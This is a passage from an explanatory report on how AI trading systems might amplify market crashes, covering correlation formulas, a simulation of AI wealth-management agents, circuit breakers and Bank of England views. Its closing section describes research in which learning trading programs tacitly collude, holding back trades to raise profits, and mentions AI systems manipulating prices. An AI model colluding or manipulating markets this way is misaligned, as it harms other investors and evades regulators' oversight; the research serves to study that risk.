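The simplest reason to expect AI to make traders sell together is its cost. Danielsson estimates that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to run and probably billions. A few financial institutions pay for their own, but the rest have to rent from a handful of vendors. Each firm can add its own instructions and private records, which may change the answers a good deal, but firms that rent the same model still start with the same training on what a profit warning means and how serious it usually is.

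Firms could instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, making the firms less dependent on a vendor. But Danielsson points out that developers train these models on much the same data as other models, so he does not think they avoid the monoculture.

A firm that trained its own model on unusual data would still need current information. Danielsson notes that institutions rely on the same few suppliers of prices and news, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. Two quite different models that receive the same alarming headline in the same second may both recommend selling, as two human analysts might.

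The firms also have similar goals. Investors commonly judge fund managers against the same share index over the same period, and a manager who loses money alongside everybody else is safer than one who loses it alone. If firms train or instruct their AI to beat a common benchmark without straying far from it, that pushes the systems towards holding similar shares before any news arrives.

Similar risk limits can also make firms sell at the same time, even when their models disagree. Many firms measure risk by how much prices have moved recently, and reduce their holdings when that number rises. Two funds with opposite opinions of a company will both sell its shares if their limits require it.

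*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (April 2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason why the similarity might persist. In its model, AI becomes more attractive to each firm as other firms adopt it, and under some conditions firms acting sensibly in their own interest converge on the same strategies. The model also includes self-fulfilling forecasts. If many funds sell because their systems forecast a fall, the price falls and the forecast looks good. Meanwhile, human analysts lose skill because they no longer practise, which makes them a poorer alternative to AI. The AI would then have to perform much worse than it did when a firm adopted it before the firm would give it up. The paper derives this result mathematically from the model's assumptions rather than from records of firms that tried to stop using AI.

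Supervisors might have the same blind spots as the firms. Danielsson expects most authorities to use the same frontier vendors as the firms, or weaker open-weight models, because they cannot build equally capable models themselves. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception. A supervisor is supposed to notice dangers that no single firm can see. If its AI misses the same danger as the firms' AI, everybody may take their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong.

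### From a headline to a crash

Suppose a news agency reports that a large bank may be unable to repay its lenders. AI systems at 100 funds read the report within a second or two and rate it as very bad. The funds may still trade differently, because some own no bank shares, some sold them last week, and some follow strategies that buy after bad news. The correlation between the funds' order flows is therefore normally lower than the correlation between their AI systems' ratings.

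The formula for combined order flow, σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ), gives the effect of whatever correlation remains. It comes from adding up variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation). Each of the N funds contributes σ², and each fund's overlap with each of the other N − 1 contributes ρσ². Let σ be 50 million dollars. If the 100 funds trade independently, their combined net buying or selling is typically

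50 million × √100 = 0.5 billion dollars.

If the correlation ρ is 0.3, it is

50 million × √(100 + 9,900 × 0.3) ≈ 2.8 billion dollars.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. It makes the typical imbalance more than five times as large, even though no fund trades more. If order flows follow a bell curve, net selling would exceed about 1.2 billion dollars on one day in a hundred with independent funds, and about 6.4 billion with correlated funds.

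More funds do not bring much more variety. Going from 100 independent funds to 400 only doubles the typical imbalance, to 1 billion dollars, because most of the extra orders cancel. With a correlation of 0.3 it almost quadruples, to 11 billion. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent traders,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gets closer and closer to 1/ρ as N grows. At a correlation of 0.3 that limit is about 3.3. A market could have thousands of such funds, and their combined trading would still swing as if three or four investors had divided the money between them.

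How far the price falls depends on the market's depth at that moment. At 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, standing offers to buy E-Mini futures came to about $2.65 billion. A sale of $0.5 billion would have used up less than a fifth of them, while one of $2.8 billion would have exhausted them unless new buyers had arrived in time.

The fall is itself news. Some funds that ignored the headline have models that follow prices, and others have risk limits that the fall has just breached. Suppose each fall of 1 per cent triggers sales that push the price down by a further 0.6 per cent. That second fall triggers a third of 0.36 per cent, then one of 0.216 per cent, and so on. The total is

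1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent.

If each 1 per cent fall triggers a further fall of k per cent, the total fall is 1/(1 − k) times the first. This factor is 5 when k is 0.8 and 20 when k is 0.95, so a small increase in k matters much more in a fragile market, where k is already close to 1, than in a stable one. The effects of correlation and feedback multiply. If the price falls in proportion to net selling, the correlated funds in this example cause a fall about 14 times as large as independent funds would without feedback.

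Whether an AI system joins the selling depends on how it judges the shock. Danielsson starts from the idea that financial institutions pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care mostly about survival on the other. When a shock comes, each institution can run, by selling and withdrawing its money, or stay. Staying is right if there is no real crisis, and an AI that stays may even calm the market by buying. In a real crisis, the right choice is to run first. His example is Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 owing money to several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

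An institution's best choice therefore depends on what it expects most of the others to do, and each AI system can learn about that from prices. When one system stops offering to buy, the price moves, and the others can treat the move as information and follow without communicating or agreeing to do so. Danielsson says that the systems may end up absorbing the shock or making it worse, but that a monoculture makes the bad outcome more likely because the same few models interpret the same signals in the same way. It is not obvious why similarity should favour the bad outcome, since identical models could also all decide to stay in the market. His best reason is that AI is least reliable in extreme events, because its training data contain few examples of them. He also thinks that an AI is more likely to run if it expects official help to arrive too late.

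Investors who borrow may be forced to sell. Suppose a fund has 20 million dollars of its own and 80 million of borrowed money, and its lender lets it hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If its 100 million dollars of shares fall by 2.5 per cent, its own money shrinks to 17.5 million and it may hold only 87.5 million in shares. It then has to sell 10 million, about a tenth of its shares, whatever trades its AI would otherwise make. Boris Vujčić, the vice president of the European Central Bank, warned of something similar in November. EconoTimes reports that he fears investors taking money out of funds with AI holdings could force those funds to sell, with more pressure where the portfolios are concentrated or rely on borrowing.

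These forced sales usually take longer than a flash crash. In Danielsson's timetable, systems react to data within seconds, funds cut their risk and withdraw their offers over minutes to hours, and lenders demand more collateral over hours to days. So only the early steps are fast enough to produce a flash crash.

Market makers can make the fall much worse. They continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. When every order is a sale, they accumulate shares that keep losing value, so they offer to buy fewer or stop. If they withdraw half of their offers and the market loses half its depth, each sale moves the price twice as far, and k rises from 0.6 to 1.2. Each round of selling is then larger than the last, and the sum no longer has a limit. The fall continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell, bargain hunters arrive or the exchange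 halts trading.

Shortages of buy and sell orders, automatic selling, forced sales and market makers withdrawing have all happened many times without modern AI. The argument that AI adds a new danger rests mostly on the claims that AI systems will start the chain by interpreting news the same way and placing the same orders, and that the later steps will follow quickly.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

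Kohli (2026), an independent researcher, tested much of this argument in a computer simulation in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, published on 30 October. Kohli imagined AI agents working as wealth managers, investing the savings of a large number of clients, and asked when the agents would sell together.

The simulated market contains 20 shares and cash. Every trading day, each client's agent forms an opinion of the shares, runs an automatic risk check and places orders. The opinion combines a view common to all AI models, a view specific to the company that provides the agent's model, something personal to the client, and a tendency to expect recent price trends to continue. The agent updates the client's preferred portfolio only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves. The agents' orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk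 check.

Kohli took the underlying price movements from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and based the providers' market shares on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. Kohli could not measure how much of the stock market such agents manage, because they do not yet operate on a large scale, so the simulations use shares from 1 to 15 per cent, with 5 per cent as the standard case.

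The simulated market moves in one-day steps, and the main measure of damage covers five days, so the simulation cannot produce a flash crash. It tests whether AI agents would sell together over several days, and provides little evidence about whether buyers would have time to react within one morning.

#### The monoculture floor

Kohli's first mathematical result gives a lower limit on how alike the agents' opinions can be. Let H be the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider, c the share of the models' views that is common to all providers, and h the share of an agent's opinion that is personal to the client. With many clients, the correlation between two agents' opinions is

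ρ = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H).

Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, based on earlier tests of how similarly language models behave. With the chatbot market shares, H is 0.66 and ρ is 0.49. The effective number of independent investors, 1/ρ, is therefore about 2.0, however many clients there are.

Splitting the clients evenly among a very large number of providers would bring H down to zero, but the effective number would rise only to 3.5, because different providers' models would still share the common view. This monoculture floor supports Danielsson's doubt that a wider choice of models would solve the problem. However, the floor depends heavily on the value of c, and it describes the agents' opinions rather than their trades.

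#### The liquidation multiplier

Kohli also derives the feedback formula 1/(1 − k), where k is the product of four quantities: the share of the market that agents manage, the fraction of that money under an automatic selling rule, the amount the rule sells for a given fall, and the effect of those sales on the price. The portfolio insurance fund described earlier, with $60 million of its $100 million in shares, had to sell $12 million after a 10 per cent fall, so its rule sells 1.2 per cent of the fund's value for each 1 per cent fall.

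If agents manage 5 per cent of the market and half of that money follows such a rule, a 1 per cent fall triggers sales worth 0.03 per cent of the market. For k to reach 0.6, those sales would have to lower prices by 0.6 per cent, which means that selling 1 per cent of the whole market would have to lower prices by 20 per cent. The formula also implies a critical market share for agents, above which k exceeds 1 and each round of selling triggers a larger one, without limit.

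Kohli's main simulations stayed far below that point. In the standard version, each sale moves the price less than the one before, so the cascades die out. Kohli also tried a harsher version in which every sale moves the price equally, every agent follows an automatic selling rule and agents manage 20 per cent of the market. Even then, the estimate of k reached only 0.06, which adds about 6 per cent to a fall rather than 150 per cent. But Kohli estimated k from how agents' trades respond to the previous day's price change, so the estimate leaves out feedback within a day and does not show what could happen in ten minutes.

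A spiral can also develop over days if the market loses enough depth. In one test, Kohli made each day's orders move prices more when the market was turbulent, as if market makers were pulling back. Losses stayed limited when turbulence could at most double an order's effect, but when it could triple the effect, the agents' impact on prices grew without limit in one of the three simulated markets.

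#### How much the agents add to a fall

Kohli measures how far the agents push the market down over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded in only the worst 1 per cent of such periods. This fall is 0.62 per cent when agents manage 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they manage 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. The figures are rough, since a separate set of runs of the standard case gave 1.95 per cent instead of 1.41. They are also small compared with the worst falls in the historical data, but they add to whatever the market was already doing.

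The agents hardly affect the market on ordinary days. Even when they manage 15 per cent of it, yearly share-price volatility rises only from 19.5 to 19.7 per cent. This fits Adrian's view that AI could look harmless in normal conditions and still do harm in a crisis.

Kohli replayed the price movements of past crises with agents added. When the agents managed a tenth of the market, they deepened the 2020 pandemic crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a 39.7 per cent fall in the 20 shares. They added 2.5 points to the fall in 1998 and 1.8 in the European debt crisis of 2011. In the long decline of 2008 they made the low point slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. Agents of this kind are therefore most dangerous in fast crashes. The 2020 figure should be read with caution, however, because it is based on agents managing far more money than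 they do now.

#### Why fewer models did not mean bigger crashes

Kohli found no sign that the market falls further when everyone uses the same model, as it should if a monoculture causes joint selling. With the standard settings, losses differed little between a market in which every agent had independent opinions and one with a single provider. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, the loss was smaller with a single provider (1.44 per cent) than with independent opinions (2.05 per cent). Kohli also created 240 markets with randomly chosen features, and the concentration of providers did not help predict which would suffer the largest losses.

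The agents mostly judge which shares are better than others, so an agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's. If a million agents agree, the first company's share price rises sharply and the second's falls, but the index barely moves. Kohli calls this crowding.

In the simulation, crowding can even soften a general fall, because the effect of the agents' orders on a price grows with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. An order of a given size therefore matters less when the imbalance is already large. Suppose agents have sold 9 units of one share and bought 9 of another, which has moved the prices by −3 and +3. If they now sell one more unit of each, the first effect goes from −3 to −3.16 and the second from +3 to +2.83, an average fall of about 0.17. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered each price by 1. When Kohli replaced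 the square root with a straight line, this apparent benefit of concentration mostly disappeared, but concentration still did not make the losses larger.

Kohli concludes that concentration on a few models drives crowding in individual shares instead, but the evidence for this is mixed. Price distortions between shares grew by about a third when agents acted more strongly on their opinions, and shrank by 10 to 15 per cent when the advice became more personal. Replacing the lopsided set of providers with ten equal ones reduced the distortions by only 1 per cent in the standard case, which is within the margin of error, and by 5 per cent when agents acted more strongly. The simulation thus links crowding more to agents having similar opinions and acting on them strongly than to the number of companies supplying the models.

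The large market-wide sales came from automatic risk checks, which can make agents sell together even when they disagree about every company. Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which reduces a client's shares when recent price swings grow too large. A client who normally has 60 per cent in shares has a target of 12 per cent a year. If the estimated volatility of that portfolio doubles to 24 per cent, the agent cuts the shares to 30 per cent. A cautious client who normally has only 30 per cent in shares has a target of 6 per cent, but that portfolio also swings half as much, so both clients reach their limits on about the same day, when the market's volatility passes 20 per cent. In addition, three agents in ten halve a client's shares once the client has lost more than 15 per cent.

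Some of this result comes from Kohli's settings, since the formula for the targets makes the limits coincide and the paper assumes how many agents follow them. But the comparisons show that timing matters more than opinion. Kohli gave a traditional automated adviser the same opinions but let it review each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The AI agents, which check every client daily and trade at once, caused a loss 1.47 to 1.90 times as large. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones barely changed the market-wide loss, whereas varying the rules, slowing the trades and capping them under stress cut it by 63 per cent.

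This weakens the simple monoculture argument, but much of Breeden's still holds. Hers depends on agents responding similarly to the same triggers, and a shared volatility limit is such a trigger even if the agents run on different models. This also makes the danger less new, because the rules in the simulation resemble the portfolio insurance of 1987. AI matters mainly because it could apply these rules to many more people's savings, every day and without delay.

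#### When a shared model makes a mistake

Concentration did matter in one kind of simulated accident, which resembles the shared flaw and manipulated inputs that worry Barr. Kohli made some agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, as if they had received manipulated news or a faulty data feed. The market fell by as much as 1.05 per cent when the error affected only the dominant provider, which had 80 per cent of the agents. It fell by 0.67 per cent when the error affected a provider with 40 per cent of the agents, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers.

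When the error reached every provider, however, the fall was 1.22 per cent with one dominant company and 1.28 per cent with ten equal ones. A true and alarming headline would probably have a similar effect, since every model would receive it. Using many different models therefore protects a market against a mistake by one of them, but not against an error or alarming news that reaches them all.

Kohli's agents follow fixed equations and are not real language models, so their degree of similarity is an assumption of the simulation rather than a result. The simulation represents other investors only through a formula for how prices respond to orders, so nobody in this market can anticipate the agents' sales and buy the shares cheaply, or sell first and deepen the fall.

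## The case that markets can absorb AI trading

People who think markets can absorb AI trading point mostly to investors who would buy when AI agents sell too much. Kohli's simulation leaves these investors out. Real markets also have firms with very different purposes, programs that may keep trading when people would flee, and rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. People who hold this view expect these features to keep most falls small or brief, though few would rule out another crash.

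### Buying what others oversell

Suppose a popular model overreacts to profit warnings. Funds that use it push a company's share price down by 5 per cent when the news justifies 3, and the price recovers over the next few days. Anyone who studies past prices can find this pattern and earn about 2 per cent by buying after the next warning. As more investors do this, they buy sooner, and the overreaction shrinks. A monoculture should therefore weaken itself, because the more alike most firms' systems are, the more a firm can earn from one that trades differently.

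In prediction markets, people bet on future events, such as whether an official will use a certain word at a press conference. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conference on 19 May that people bet too often on words they had heard of, so anyone who bet against every listed word made money (transcript, *Policy Session 4*, 2026). About two hours after the Wall Street Journal reported this, the profit was gone, because many traders had used AI to write programs that made the same bets. Kedrosky told the story as a warning about herding, but the herd's trades also corrected a wrong price.

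Flash crashes are evidence that buyers return after a sharp fall, since a price rebounds only if somebody buys. In 2010, buyers returned to the E-Mini market after a five-second pause in trading. The dispute is about how far the price can fall before they return.

The best-known reason to expect buyers of underpriced assets to arrive late comes from "The Limits of Arbitrage," a 1997 paper by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Arbitrage strictly means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive, but economists also use the word for buying whatever looks underpriced. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that most professionals who do this invest other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell a good trade that hasn't paid off yet from a bad one, so they withdraw money after losses.

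In their model, the market value of a company is what ordinary investors will pay plus what the specialist funds put in. Suppose a company is really worth 100 million dollars, but ordinary investors are frightened and will pay only 80 million. The funds put in 10 million, which raises the value to 90 million. Then the ordinary investors become more frightened and will pay only 70 million. If the funds' clients stay, the funds keep all their shares, now worth 8.75 million, and the company's value falls to 78.75 million. If the clients withdraw two dollars for every dollar lost, the funds have to sell two-fifths of their shares, and the value falls to 75 million. The shares are now a much better bargain, but the funds have only half as much money to buy them with.

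Clients take days or weeks to withdraw their money, which is too slow to matter in a flash crash. But a firm's own risk limits can also force it to sell or stop buying within minutes of a loss. A buyer also has to decide whether the price is wrong or somebody else knows something the buyer doesn't. In the 2010 flash crash, many firms' systems stopped trading because the price moves were too large to trust.

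The market for US government bonds offers evidence for both sides of the argument. In a speech titled *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2025) said that hedge funds' share of these bonds grew from about 4.6 per cent in early 2021 to 10.3 per cent in early 2025. Most of their trades exploit small price differences between related securities, using a lot of borrowed money. This normally makes the market more efficient, but if the differences widen, demands for collateral or the funds' own risk managers can force large sales of bonds. In April 2025 the funds unwound one popular trade of this kind, while another continued because they could still borrow as usual. Cook called such unwinding rare.

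The British government bond market faced a similar test in early 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Some hedge funds closed positions they had in common, and their net borrowing against these bonds fell by 19 billion pounds, or 21 per cent. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), this amplified the rise in yields, but the market absorbed the trades, partly because lenders kept lending.

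Neither episode shows that AI caused or prevented anything, but they suggest that arbitrage fails mainly when traders lose funding, not after an ordinary shock. The argument is also stronger for common mistakes than for rare ones, which are the kind Adrian warns about. Other traders have many chances to notice and profit from a model that overreacts every week, but they have almost no data on one that overreacts once in five years, and a fund that keeps cash idle for that day will earn less than its rivals in the meantime.

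### One model, different orders

Firms can share a model and still trade in opposite directions. The portfolio insurance fund described earlier had to sell 12 million dollars of shares after a 10 per cent fall. Now take a pension fund that also starts with 60 million in shares and 40 million in other assets, but has a rule to keep 60 per cent of its money in shares. After the same fall it has 54 million in shares out of 94 million, so it needs 56.4 million and must buy 2.4 million. If both funds ask the same language model about the news, they may get the same answer, but their purposes still lead them to opposite trades. (The pension fund may not buy until the end of the month, which is little help in the first ten minutes.)

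Firms also have different information. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at the French business school HEC Paris, told the Atlanta Fed panel that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 sets of alternative data, meaning information from outside company accounts and market prices. Two funds can run the same algorithm on different data and get different signals. Foucault therefore doubted that AI would necessarily increase herding, unless fund managers all chose the same data. He said he had not researched the question, and he also raised the concern that trading algorithms may increasingly learn from one another's trades, because they produce market data as well as use it.

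Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, was more worried about the models themselves. He said firms that use the same vendor will share its errors, and advised them to use several vendors for important decisions and to try open-weight models. Kohli's simulation suggests that these steps would do little about market falls that start because firms have similar risk limits.

Such limits are the main weakness in the argument from diversity, since they can make funds sell together even when they disagree. The differences that keep the correlation ρ low on ordinary days then matter less, just when they are needed. In evidence to the British Parliament's Treasury Committee, published as *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall described a similar mistake that banks made before the 2008 financial crisis. They had bundled mortgages from different parts of the United States and counted on few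 of them failing together. Then the whole country got into trouble at the same time, and the correlation went from very low to very high. Hall said the institutions that lost most had not realised how much depended on the correlation. A supervisor who measured ρ in a quiet year could make the same mistake by assuming it would stay low in a crisis.

Kedrosky thinks convergence could come quickly. In his own simulation, markets began to move in step once AI traders made up about 6 per cent of them, or even less, and a series of crises followed. His AI traders watch the whole market and adapt to what the others are doing, whereas Kohli's follow fixed equations, which may be why Kohli found only modest effects at similar proportions. Kedrosky called the work experimental and told the panel little about how he had built it, so the 6 per cent figure deserves less weight than the contrast between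 the two simulations. AI traders that start out different may not stay that way if they learn from each other, because a successful strategy attracts imitators.

### Can a program panic?

A program has no job or savings to lose, so it will not sell in a panic. Cook thought generative AI might steady prices by adjusting to events better than older, more rigid programs. She also cited an experiment by Federal Reserve economists in which AI agents were less prone than people to ignore what they knew and copy others.

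Faster trading can also help by shortening the time in which people trade at outdated prices. If bad news cuts the fair price of a share from 100 to 95 dollars, somebody who buys at 99 before the price adjusts overpays by 4 dollars. With faster trading the price drops suddenly, but there is no reason for it to rebound, so the drop is not a flash crash in the sense used here.

As Cook said, the evidence on fast trading is mixed. Some studies of high-frequency traders have found that programs acting separately but simultaneously on the same signal can make prices too volatile and push them away from what the shares are worth. This is the parallel reaction Adrian describes, and it happened without generative AI. Other studies found that correlated trading helped prices reflect information without making them more volatile, and that popular arbitrage strategies removed price differences between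 exchanges. Similar trades are useful until they push a price past its proper level, when they become harmful. Cook concluded that generative AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable.

Programs can also behave as if they had panicked. A system that has been instructed or has learned to limit losses sends the same sell order as a frightened person, probably sooner. Danielsson's argument that it is better to get out first in a real crisis does not depend on fear either.

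Language models may have the opposite fault. Kedrosky and his colleagues gave them disguised versions of seven major market episodes, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to underreact to real crises and overreact to trivial events. Kedrosky blames their training data, since the models learn from what people write and people are bad at predicting turning points. If he is right, such models would not lead the rush to sell that Danielsson expects in a true crisis. They might instead cause unnecessary selling on days when little has happened, when other investors should find it easiest to buy.

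Foucault warned of a slower danger, that when quick, rough signals become cheap, investors have less reason to pay for careful research. He and two colleagues found that American share analysts had become better at forecasting profits in the near future and worse at forecasting them two or more years ahead, and they connected this with the rise of alternative data. Investors who know what a company is worth in the long run are the most likely to buy its shares in a crash. If AI reduces their number, it could weaken the first argument for calm, even while prices look more efficient every day.

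### How the brakes work

The broadest circuit breaker in the United States stops trading in all shares. Under rules in force since 2013, exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., so that the market can close normally at 4 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

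A trading halt gives people time to find out whether the news is true and gives buyers time to raise money. It also interrupts the cycle in which falling prices trigger automatic selling, because programs have no new prices to respond to. But a fund that has to repay a lender will still need to sell when trading resumes.

The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of them. That is encouraging, although nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. A flash crash can also be too small to trigger a halt. In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow lost about 9 per cent, less than the 10 per cent fall then needed to stop trading. Even under today's rules, a fall of 6 per cent in three minutes would not stop the market.

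Individual shares have their own limits, called price bands. For most of the day, a large company's shares may trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes, and the bands are wider for most smaller companies. If the average is 100 dollars, nobody can sell below 95. When the best offer to sell stays at 95 for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. It then collects orders and reopens trading with an auction that sets a single price for all of them. These bands would have prevented the trades at one cent in 2010. But they move with the average, so a share could lose 4 per cent every five minutes without a pause.

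Trading firms and brokers apply limits to orders before they reach the exchange. An SEC rule from 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. European rules require similar checks and a way to cancel all of a firm's orders at once. These limits can catch an order like Citigroup's in 2022, but they would not stop many firms from placing sensible sell orders in the same second.

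Exchanges can also restrict the kind of program that trades. Cook said CME had reminded its members that they must be able to explain and reproduce anything their algorithms do on its market. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question, so she thought such steps might limit its use for placing orders directly.

### When halts made things worse

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5 per cent within minutes of the opening. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but price bands led to 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff.

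Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, trading firms buy the fund and sell the basket until the two prices match. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had opened late or were also paused. The firms could not tell what a basket was worth or sell it to protect themselves, so they offered to buy the funds only at very low prices, or not at all. A Vanguard fund of consumer-goods companies fell by about 32 per cent while its holdings fell by about 9 per cent. Some funds then hit the upper band as their prices recovered, which paused them again.

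The trading halts had stopped the arbitrage that would have corrected the prices. So the arguments for calm can't simply be combined, because a halt in one place can keep buyers from acting in another. The damage was brief, and the exchanges have since changed their reopening auctions to make repeated halts less likely.

China's experience was worse. On 4 January 2016 the country introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent. The index reached both limits that day, the second only minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

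Economists call the likely cause a magnet effect. When the price approaches a limit, investors who fear they won't be able to sell later hurry to sell now, which pushes the price to the limit. The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the American ones, so after the first halt everybody could see that the second was close. Investors were also already worried about China's currency and economy, and shares kept falling for weeks after the rule ended, so the rule was not the only cause. Still, AI systems that know the rules could also sell ahead of a halt, and faster than the Chinese investors did.

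It is hard to predict how learning programs will respond to a change in market rules. Foucault and his colleagues let such programs set prices in a simulated market and then changed the tick size, the smallest allowed difference between two prices. The programs did not respond as economic theory predicted. This result is a reason to test trading halts on AI traders before relying on them, although the experiment did not involve halts.

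### Markets without common halts

Many markets lack even these trading halts. Europe has no equivalent of the American market-wide halt for shares. Its exchanges set their own thresholds for pausing individual shares, so a share can stop trading on one exchange and continue on another. Corporate bonds and US government bonds trade largely through dealers and electronic platforms without a common halt, although exchanges can pause government bond futures. Cryptocurrency exchanges stay open day and night and have no common halt.

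Currencies have none either. When sterling fell in October 2016, the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in its sterling contracts while the main currency market carried on. The official report on the episode suggested that the pause may have added to the trouble, because some firms relied on futures prices to set their own and withdrew without them.

Halts also have to be quick enough. Price bands work automatically at machine speed, but a kill switch often depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. At a February meeting of the Bank of England's public-private group on AI, members said that AI agents may make decisions so quickly that kill switches become harder to use in time (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Breeden asked at Sintra whether markets with AI agents would need new market-wide guardrails.

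### How the Bank of England's position moved

The Bank of England has partly accepted the case for calm. Its Financial Policy Committee listed AI in financial markets among four areas to watch in the April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* report. On 15 October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that his colleagues saw no systemic risk from the AI that firms had already adopted. He called the dangers "hypothetical future worlds" and said it was too early to recommend new powers. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he named herding and closer links between important markets as possible risks. Hall also said that AI was much riskier as a trading agent than as a research assistant.

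The members of Parliament were less calm, and in January 2026 they criticised the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for what they called a "wait-and-see" approach, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026). Sarah Breeden rejected that description on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), pointing to the Bank's surveys of firms and its work on simulating how AI agents might herd.

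The record of the committee's March meeting, which the Bank of England published the same day, supported both sides. Members found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in their core trading, partly because firms thought it too unpredictable to be worth the risk. This caution also limits the danger to markets, perhaps more than anything else so far. But members expected the risks to grow, possibly fast, as the technology improved and firms changed their minds. They also noted that a firm has little reason to consider the harm to others if its agents make markets more prone to sharp moves.

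By November the warnings were stronger. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall himself now said autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, singly and in groups. It also described how markets had coped with a rise in French government bond yields. Hedge funds' selling had probably contributed to the rise, but the trouble had hardly spread, and British government bonds had traded normally.

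According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited, and only 2 per cent of firms in an October survey reported agents with broad autonomy. But the committee now warned that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to act, even if every system worked as intended. Adrian had written something similar in July. Few such agents were trading in 2026, so the markets' good record that year is weak evidence of how they would cope with many.

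## The case that manipulation and collusion are the greater danger

The AI agents in Kohli's simulation respond to prices and risk limits but do not account for how other traders will respond to them. Some economists see more danger in systems that do. Such a system could hold back from competing with its rivals, or push a price up or down so that other investors follow. Goldstein (2026), a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that studying each trading algorithm alone is not enough, because each one learns from a market that consists partly of the others. The paper, written for the Sintra forum where Adrian also spoke, does not rank this danger against parallel reaction. But a survey of research on trading, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), calls collusion without any agreement the leading concern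 about learning agents.

### How trading programs learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to find out whether trading programs would collude without being told to. A few informed speculators know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Slow-moving investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without asking why it moved. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent which. At the end of each round, everybody learns the true value, and the next round starts with a new asset.

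Speculators in such a market can each earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at 100 dollars is worth 112, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by a dollar. (In the full model, the market maker works out how far to move the price.) If each places the most profitable order given what the other does, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises to 108, and each earns 16,000 dollars. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise to only 106 and each would earn 18,000. But either of them could then earn 20,250 by buying 4,500 while the other still bought 3,000. Restraint therefore lasts only if cheating reduces a speculator's later profits, or if the speculators fail to notice that cheating is profitable.

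The speculators in the simulation are programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of what it expects to earn from each possible order in each situation. It usually places the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random, though less and less often as time passes. After each round it updates the estimate for the order it has just placed:

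new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profits. The programs cannot send each other messages and remember only the previous round, but they still trade less and earn more than competitors would.

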